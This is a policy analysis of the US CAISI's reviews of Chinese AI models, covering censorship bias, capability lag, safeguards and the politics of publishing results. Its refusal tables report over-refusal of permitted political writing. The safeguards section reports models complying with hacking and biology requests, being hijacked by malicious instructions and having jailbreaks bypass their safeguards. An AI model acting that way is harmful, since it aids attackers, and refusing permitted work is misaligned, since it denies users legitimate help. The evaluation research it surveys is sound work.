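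Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, suggest that the two countries discuss how to run tests without revealing what is in them. The countries could, for example, compare ways of organizing a team of attackers while keeping the attacks themselves secret. Knight and Singer also suggest that the British institute could act as an intermediary, since it has the expertise and can talk to both governments. Sheehan adds that learning to test for a dangerous skill can come close to learning how to build it, and would share only methods that improve safety much more than capability.

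This advice is sensible for a dialogue, but it gives a verifier little to check. If A announces that B's model failed a secret test, B can't confirm the result, even if the two sides understand each other's general approach well. An agreement on hacking would probably have to base its limits on tests that both sides can see, even though these measure the danger less well.

### Judgments about political content

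CAISI's scores for party narratives would be its hardest findings to produce jointly. An explosion's yield is the same whoever measures it, and the seismologists ended up disagreeing about one number. The United States and China have no such shared measure for the status of Taiwan, and a Chinese institute could hardly sign a report that called the Party's position misleading.

The two institutes could agree on a narrower test. Each government would submit a list of its own official positions, and both institutes would count how often each country's models repeat positions from either list, without ruling on whether they are true. They could count refusals separately. The Chinese side would probably not dispute that DeepSeek's models repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan, because the models are supposed to repeat it. The count would also show how often American models repeat Washington's positions,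 which CAISI has never measured. It could not support the words "inaccurate and misleading", which mattered most to the American officials who asked for the original test.

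## Whether independent tests confirm the findings

Researchers outside government have tested models from many of the same companies as CAISI, and in a few cases the same versions. Their results confirm that Chinese models lean toward the Chinese Communist Party's positions, although the size of the lean varies a lot with the test. They also confirm that Chinese models trail the leading American models, but most estimates of the gap are shorter than the eight months CAISI gave for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

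### Censorship and party narratives

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that it had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the GPT and Llama models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

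DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the GPT models. When the Chinese models answered inaccurately, they sometimes disputed the question, left out the main fact, or invented one. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. The Chinese models failed in different ways and at different rates, and BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate than the GPT models.

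These results support CAISI's main finding on censorship. They also cover refusals, which CAISI's alignment score may not register. DeepSeek refused more than a third of the time. The two sets of figures are hard to compare, though, because Pan and Xu picked subjects that Beijing is known to suppress, and seven of their nine models date from 2023.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Bratislava, covers newer models, and most of its questions are not about China. The Estonian intelligence report on DeepSeek inspired the experiment. The researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on subjects from cuisine to press freedom. Claude, Anthropic's model, then scored how much the answers discussed China instead of the country in the question.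 When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 soon moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party of China.

On the ten most sensitive topics, China displaced much or all of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Chinese. The rate rose from 35% in English to 75% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 8% to 62% for Z.ai's GLM-5, but stayed at about 14% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. CAISI had found the same general pattern. Every Chinese model for which it published scores in both languages scored higher in Chinese.

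The CEIAS experiment has several weaknesses. It included no American models, asked each question once per language, and relied on a single AI scorer. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, where the companies hosting them may add their own instructions. The ten topics are the worst of the 40 tested. Across all 40, the researcher flagged 551 answers, just under 10% if they all come from the 5,760 answers in the English run.

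Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, tested newer models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for the evaluation company Vals AI. Most of the recent Chinese models rarely refused political questions and often endorsed official positions instead. DeepSeek's latest model was the exception, with a high refusal rate.

Chinese rules may encourage models to answer rather than refuse. According to CEIAS, before public release a model must handle at least 90% of a 2,000-question test acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. A model that refused to discuss any political subject could exceed that limit.

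Ozerov also found many exceptions. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash's answer was yes, with a list of evidence. Chinese models generally leaned less toward Beijing when they were told that they were deployed in the United States or when they ran inside software for coding agents. Requiring a yes or no answer sometimes changed the results substantially. A figure such as CAISI's "four times as many" narratives therefore describes the results of one way of asking, and a customer using the same model as a coding agent might see far fewer of these narratives.

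Results also depend heavily on what each test counts as a failure. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports a test by the German company Aleph Alpha, in which models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers on only 17 to 41% of 967 sensitive topics. CAISI's scores for Chinese models, between about 1% and 26%, suggest a milder problem, but CAISI counted talking points, while Aleph Alpha counted refusals and evasions as failures. Aleph Alpha also develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

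### Deliberate tuning or censored text

CAISI's scores could not show whether developers had tuned their models to follow the Party or whether the models had picked up its positions from censored text. Outside research has found evidence for both.

Pan and Xu looked for signs of tuning. If censored Chinese text fully explained the refusals, they should depend mostly on the language of the question. Models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the gap between Chinese and American developers was much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between developers was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu call this suggestive and warn that their study does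 not establish a cause.

Censored text affects American models too. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt compared models' answers to the same questions in Simplified characters, used in mainland China, and Traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording was identical, so a translation error could not explain a difference. They also trained a program to distinguish censored from uncensored Chinese writing with 91% accuracy, and used it to analyze the answers.

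Independent researchers found censorship bias in every model they tested, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, but when asked in Traditional characters, it described detention camps and genocide.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues tested whether training on state media makes a model's answers more favorable to the Chinese government. They found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in a public training dataset, 1.64% of the Chinese total, matched material from state-coordinated media. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

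The researchers also had nine people compare commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. The raters, who did not know which answer came from which language, judged the Chinese one more favorable to Beijing in 75.3% of comparisons. The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots this way, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

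The American models CAISI used for comparison are therefore not a neutral baseline. In CAISI's own tests, they matched misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points 2 to 3% of the time. Readers of the DeepSeek report would be wrong to conclude that American models are free of Beijing's influence, particularly when used in Chinese.

### Products built on Chinese models

Many companies build their own models from Chinese ones, and CAISI's censorship scores may not apply to these derived models. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported an experiment in which CTGT, a San Francisco company, distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT tested both models on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps,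 while the distilled model said the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

CTGT's result covers only one pair of models, and CTGT did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. CTGT had designed the new model for financial work, so its training data may have included few of DeepSeek's political answers. Other ways of building on a Chinese model may keep more of the slant. Ozerov found that some modified versions of Qwen leaned less toward Beijing, but the original lean could still "creep out". The Swedish-funded study had found official guidance in foreign chatbots built on Chinese models. CAISI's finding about the original models stands, but anyone worried about a particular product would have to test it.

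### American models and criticism of authoritarian governments

CAISI did not test whether American models are reluctant to criticize governments. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested this in March 2026. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked eight American models and two from DeepSeek to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including China, actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while the other five, including the United States and Taiwan, do not.

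On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the freer places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, but the rates varied widely.

| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
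| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against President Trump in all five attempts and refused all five times to write one against President Xi. The study's table on Taiwan contradicts some of these rates and seems to have the Google and DeepSeek rows swapped.

Pan and Xu found that GPT models almost never refused questions about Chinese politics, while GPT-5.2 had a 24% refusal rate in the Oversight Board's test. These results are compatible because Pan and Xu mostly asked for information, while the Oversight Board asked for political material, and a model can explain what happened in Tiananmen Square but decline to write a flyer about it.

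The refusals also don't mean that American models favor authoritarian governments. The models were more likely to recommend supporting the government in the freer places. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion on whether to support the authorities in a restrictive country, it answered no. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited the danger to the user. The Oversight Board could not tell whether the refusals came from training data, company policy or something else.

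American regulators have been looking for a different problem from the one the Oversight Board found. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy aimed at companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers it speculative that companies do this, but thinks the problem the Oversight Board found is real.

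### The capability lag

Outside estimates differ most from CAISI's on how far Chinese models are behind. CAISI puts DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier, while an online tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, estimates 2.2 months using an index from Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek itself claims a gap of about two months.

Private tests probably explain much of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, compares when closed and open models first reached the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 reached in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. In the most recent data, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to do well on that kind of test.

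CAISI's eight-month estimate is at the low end of the range for private tests, and private or held-out tests accounted for much of V4 Pro's poor rating. The estimate is therefore plausible, though private tests have biases too. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's service, so the developer may see them. The analysis names ARC-AGI-2, which carried a fifth of the weight in CAISI's rating, as one test with this problem. Any resulting advantage would go to the closed American models and make the gap look longer than it is.

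In a comment on the same analysis, a reader compared CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores with the ARC Prize team's own. CAISI gave Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%, while the ARC Prize team gave them about 69% and 85%, so CAISI's settings evidently did not inflate the American models' scores. The comment gives no ARC Prize score for V4 Pro, so it is unclear whether CAISI's settings lowered that model's score by the same amount.

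The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the leading models since January. On its capability index, the average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI had placed V4 Pro level with GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the leader. Epoch AI and CAISI may therefore agree more closely on the size of the capability gap than their estimates in months suggest, because the leading models do not improve at a constant speed.

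For hacking alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. AISI, a British institute, is also a government body and is CAISI's testing partner, so its result is weaker confirmation than a private group's would be. Barry estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, about three months behind on a general index.

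| Estimate | Model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | About 8 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General index | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General index | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
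| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | About 3 |

The estimates in the table cover different models and tests and count the lag differently, so they don't show that China closed most of the gap between May and December. Raschka's three months is the lag on December 3. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew to 93 because no better open model appeared in the next 29 days. CAISI published its figure a week after V4 Pro's release, so 64 days is the fairer number to compare with it.

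The estimates show different trends. AISI found that the cyber gap, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. *How far behind are open models* found that the general gap had been growing since January 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

Some of the lag also has little to do with China. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind the closed leaders, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. But all these estimates use publicly available models, so the lag behind American companies' unreleased models could be longer.

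### Safeguards and hijacking

Outside tests support CAISI's warnings about safeguards more than its praise of GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks. The model refused none of them, unlike Claude Opus 4.7.

SaferAI's hacking result agrees with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused an ExploitBench task. It may also be consistent with the model's refusals of openly malicious requests, if SaferAI's tasks, like ExploitBench's, were plainly worded technical work. In biology, CAISI found only that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models, so SaferAI's 0% refusal rate is a harsher result. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 also suggest that refusals by Z.ai's models are easy to get around.

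Epoch AI's work supports CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable at hacking. In October, Epoch AI researchers reported that the model had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This result measures what the model can do, not how its safeguards compare with those of American models.

CAISI's published tests did not cover the insecure code that CrowdStrike found R1 writing. According to CEIAS, R1's baseline rate of writing such code was about 19%. The rate rose by up to 50% on politically sensitive subjects, which would bring it to a maximum of about 28% if the increase is relative to the baseline.

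None of these tests measured agent hijacking, so they neither confirm nor contradict CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. They also can't show how much of the difference in safeguards comes from the models' training and how much from the filters around closed American models.

### Accurate findings, selectively chosen

Outside confirmation is good evidence that CAISI measured honestly, but much weaker evidence that it chose fairly what to measure and publish. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 tests, its own country's models do worse on ten of them, and it publishes only the other ten. Independent laboratories could reproduce all ten published results, and the evaluator would still have misled readers about how the two countries' models compare.

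Results for DeepSeek's R1-0528 show how much the choice of test can matter. CAISI called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and separate work by China Media Project is consistent with that finding. Yet in the Oversight Board's test, the same version was about half as likely as Claude Sonnet 4 to refuse to criticize restrictive governments. Both results can be correct, so a government could make either the Chinese or the American model look more censored by choosing which result to publish.

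CAISI's choices about what to test and publish do not always hurt China. It stopped publishing scores for party narratives after December 2025, though Ozerov and Aleph Alpha later found many pro-Beijing answers in newer models. Whatever the reason, this spared Chinese developers some bad publicity. Its choice of tests for V4 Pro did hurt China, producing a much longer lag than the public index did. To tell whether such choices amount to a bias, outsiders would need to know which tests CAISI considered or ran but did not publish. They can't learn that by repeating the published tests.

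## Who decides what is tested and published

Officials above CAISI, rather than its staff, may have decided what the office left unpublished. According to Remler, Commerce Department leaders held back CAISI's results on DeepSeek R1 for months. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the office to stop publishing its model reviews, but it had published three more reports on Chinese models by late September.

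Some of these events are on the public record, while others rest on people who would not give their names.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | The office tests DeepSeek R1, and Commerce holds the results for months | One named former official |
| April 2026 | The White House removes Collin Burns after four days as head | Departure undisputed, motive unattributed |
| May 2026 | Commerce deletes web text about testing agreements | Press report, no official explanation |
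| June 2, 2026 | President Trump signs an order creating a classified benchmarking process | Public order |
| By June 9, 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to pause its public reports | Unnamed sources |
| July 17, 2026 | CAISI publishes its report on GLM-5.2 | Public document |
| July 20, 2026 | News breaks that director Chris Fall has resigned | Commerce confirmed it |
| July 23 and September 17, 2026 | Assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 come out | Public documents |
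| October 2026 | The White House plans to take in three senior CAISI officials | Unnamed officials |
| November 2026 | CAISI officials are said to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

### From the R1 tests to the June order

Remler's first-hand account of the R1 tests, in Just Security, is uncorroborated. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, and the Senate did not confirm Lutnick until mid-February, so some delay would have been normal. But CAISI published nothing on R1 for eight months, which is hard to explain by a change of administration. If Remler is right, the government had results at about the time the first states restricted DeepSeek, and state officials had to decide without them.

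Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, headed the evaluator for four days in April 2026. Transformer reports that the White House intervened to remove him, and cites unnamed people who attribute this partly to its hostility toward Anthropic. The administration had quarrelled publicly with the company, designating it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. If an evaluator's head can lose the job over a past employer, its impartiality is in doubt toward American companies as well as Chinese ones.

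Chris Fall took over, and in May NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month, Transformer reports, Commerce removed the section of its website describing them. The announcement had already gone out by email, so the deletion hid little, but it is odd for a department to withdraw a description of agreements it had just publicized.

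The executive order of June 2 moved part of the work to other agencies. According to the letter from Senator Budd's office, it directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking ability of advanced models. Those officials also decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so a company might not see the results for its own model. Gizmodo reports that companies may volunteer models up to 30 days before wider release, and that an earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days.

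### The halt and the reports that followed it

A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of that story names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials and links the decision to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing and share its results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the Journal that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

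CAISI then published reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and no official has explained how they fit with the pause. The administration could have lifted the pause by July, approved each report as an exception, or never meant the pause to cover Chinese models. The last possibility fits the stated worry about Mythos and would also explain why the Associated Press (via ABC News) reported on November 8, after all three reports were out, that the office "has stopped publishing its research".

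CAISI's individual assessments had all been of Chinese models, so a pause that exempted them would have stopped very little that the public could see. It may have blocked planned reports on American models, but no source describes any, and NIST's pages list none published since June.

The June 2026 halt became known through a leak. Outsiders could not have detected it from the publication dates alone, because the 11-week gap between the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 was shorter than the 20-week gap before the V4 Pro report.

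CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released it on July 17. The full report carries the earlier date but quotes Z.ai's market value "as of July 17", so someone edited it after July 8. Updating a market value is harmless, but NIST also updated the Kimi K3 assessment on August 12 without noting on the page what changed. A verifier would need to log every edit, because an accused government will ask what the first version looked like.

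### Who runs CAISI

A Commerce spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that Fall had resigned after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026) noted that nobody had given a reason. Khanna's August letter to Lutnick calls the departure a resignation in one place, but in its questions cites reports that the White House ousted him. The ouster has not been officially confirmed.

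NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He still held both jobs in November.

Raman may not be the person in charge in practice. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to co-manage the office. The invitation would have come around the time of Burns's removal. Under the October plan, three senior CAISI officials would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. The sources are two unnamed officials, one at the White House and one at Commerce. In June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Lutnick, which fits their account.

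In November, Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director* (2026) relayed reports that Cairncross was leaving. If the reports are right, CAISI will have had two directors, an acting director and a change of White House overseer in about eight months.

The White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce made the move necessary. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the office more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The arrangement has another drawback for foreign governments, because the official who coordinates American AI policy also oversees the country's spy agencies. Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar in October.

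### The missing tests of party narratives

CAISI dropped its tests of Communist Party narratives before the June halt, so the halt can't have been the cause. The first report without them, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out on May 1, a month before the executive order. CAISI also left them out of its report on GLM-5.2, where it defines the scope as capabilities, security and safeguards and does not mention politics.

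Khanna linked the gap to unstable leadership in his letter, published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. The timing gives this some support, because the White House had removed Burns about a week before the V4 Pro report. But the office was able to run nine benchmarks and a cost comparison, so it could probably also have rerun a set of questions it already had.

Diplomacy with Beijing is another possible reason. Trump met Xi there in the same month that the V4 Pro report came out, and a table showing how often Chinese models repeat propaganda would have been awkward to publish just before the meeting. This is a guess based only on the timing, and Khanna's letter does not raise it. CAISI also published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability in the month Xi visited Washington, so if officials were holding back for diplomatic reasons, they did so only on propaganda.

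CAISI may also have lost confidence in the measure, or kept running the tests without releasing the scores. NIST's page still listed "malign foreign influence" in the office's mandate in late November, so nobody seems to have withdrawn the task. Khanna asked Lutnick about future tests and also asked him to explain the publication halt. A limited search found no reply to either question.

### Two ways of testing

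In late 2024 the office did publish reports on American models. The EA Crux Project, an online wiki, lists the evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the first done jointly with Britain. An evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed that December. The two institutes tested both models before release, with the companies' agreement, and published the results within about a month of the release. They reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards in most cases. Anthropic kept cooperating afterward, so a harsh public finding does not have to end a voluntary arrangement.

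By 2026 this had reversed. The office had agreements with five American companies instead of two, and published individual reports only on Chinese models.

The American side has become more secretive as it has grown. Axios reports that CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements, and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the new ones let it test models in classified settings. CAISI's mandate refers to leading unclassified evaluations. The public now learns about flaws in American models largely from the developers' own documents and the British institute. Transformer notes that the documents accompanying GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British and none found by CAISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI missed them, reported them privately or found different ones.

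Z.ai had no comparable say, because CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and publish the results without the company's consent.

Part of this difference is justified. A company that shows the government an unreleased model can still fix it, and publishing a working attack before it does would help criminals. The company can also refuse to take part next time, so CAISI has reason to be discreet. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the people already running it need a warning. But these reasons justify delaying publication of findings on American models, not withholding them indefinitely, as CAISI does.

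The US government has also restricted American models. Transformer reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. None of CAISI's reports on Chinese models had such an immediate effect. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. CAISI published no report on the model, so outsiders could not judge whether it was dangerous enough to justify the block.

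### What readers can infer from silence

An office can mislead readers by publishing only the results that suit it. It can also mislead them by publishing nothing, which is harder to detect because a missing report may mean that a model failed, that it passed, or that nobody tested it.

Suppose a country has 20 models and four of them have a serious flaw. Its evaluator tests ten, finds the flaw in two and publishes only the eight clean results. Outsiders see 12 models without a report. Two of these failed the test, and two more have the flaw but were never tested. A third of the models without a report are therefore flawed, compared with 20% of all the models, so a missing report is a mild warning. If the evaluator had named its ten models beforehand, everyone would know which two reports were missing and would have good reason to suspect both models.

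The GLM-5.2 report has a gap of this kind. CAISI lists Mythos Preview's scores on the capability tests, where it did better than any other model at building attacks on Chrome's engine. Mythos Preview is absent from the tests of hijacking and safeguards, which covered three Claude Opus models and GPT-5.5 on the American side. The omission is probably innocent, because CAISI ran those tests on publicly available versions and Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to selected organizations. Still, the report shows how dangerous the strongest American model it covers could be without showing how well that model's protections held.

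### Rules that would help

A fixed list of models to test would make missing reports visible, provided that American and Chinese models were chosen by the same rule. The rule could be a minimum number of users or a minimum score on a public benchmark. An official who wanted to protect a company would then have to break a published rule instead of just not starting a test.

Publicly committing to tests in advance would do the same for subjects. CAISI picked its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, but outsiders can't notice that a whole subject has been dropped if the commitment is private. If CAISI had published a standing list that included party narratives, it would have had to announce that it was dropping them in May, and probably explain why.

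Publication deadlines should start when the office finishes a test, because tests vary too much in length. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out seven days after the model, and the GLM-5.2 report came out 31 days after its model. Security researchers have a workable compromise for flaws that a developer can still fix. Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not the company has fixed it. The same rule would give American developers time to fix their models without keeping the findings secret forever.

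The Commerce Department already limits political involvement in the release of GDP figures. Its Bureau of Economic Analysis announces the release dates well ahead, and a White House budget office directive bars political officials from commenting until the figures are out. Under a similar rule for AI evaluations, Lutnick could not have put "American AI dominates" in the press release about DeepSeek.

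These rules don't protect the people who follow them from being fired. In August 2025, Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report, although the post carries a four-year term. The next report still came out on schedule. A public release schedule seems to be harder to remove than a director. CAISI has had no such schedule, and its director's position has not been secure.

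### Bills to put CAISI in law

The House science committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act in June 2026. Roll Call reported that the bill would provide $20 million a year through fiscal 2032 and cap the number of "critical technical experts" the office could hire. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the cap and then withdrew it.

According to Transformer, the bill also orders a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The choice would matter to Beijing, because it would be very hard to persuade a rival to accept a verifier inside the Department of War. The Energy Department's laboratories, by contrast, supplied the American measuring equipment for the 1988 nuclear experiment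 with the Soviet Union.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million for CAISI and move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license independent auditors, and leading developers would have to hire one, though they could ignore the auditor's advice. The draft would override many state AI laws. Most Democrats objected to how broadly it would do so, and by July Transformer gave the bill almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

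A statute would protect CAISI's mandate from a future Commerce secretary, but it would not necessarily have prevented the June halt. Neither Roll Call nor Transformer mentions a duty to publish in either bill. Without such a duty, the White House could still tell a permanent, better-funded office not to publish its findings.

The smaller bill had evidently not become law by late November, when the office's official page used the name "Super Intelligence" instead of the one in the bill. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
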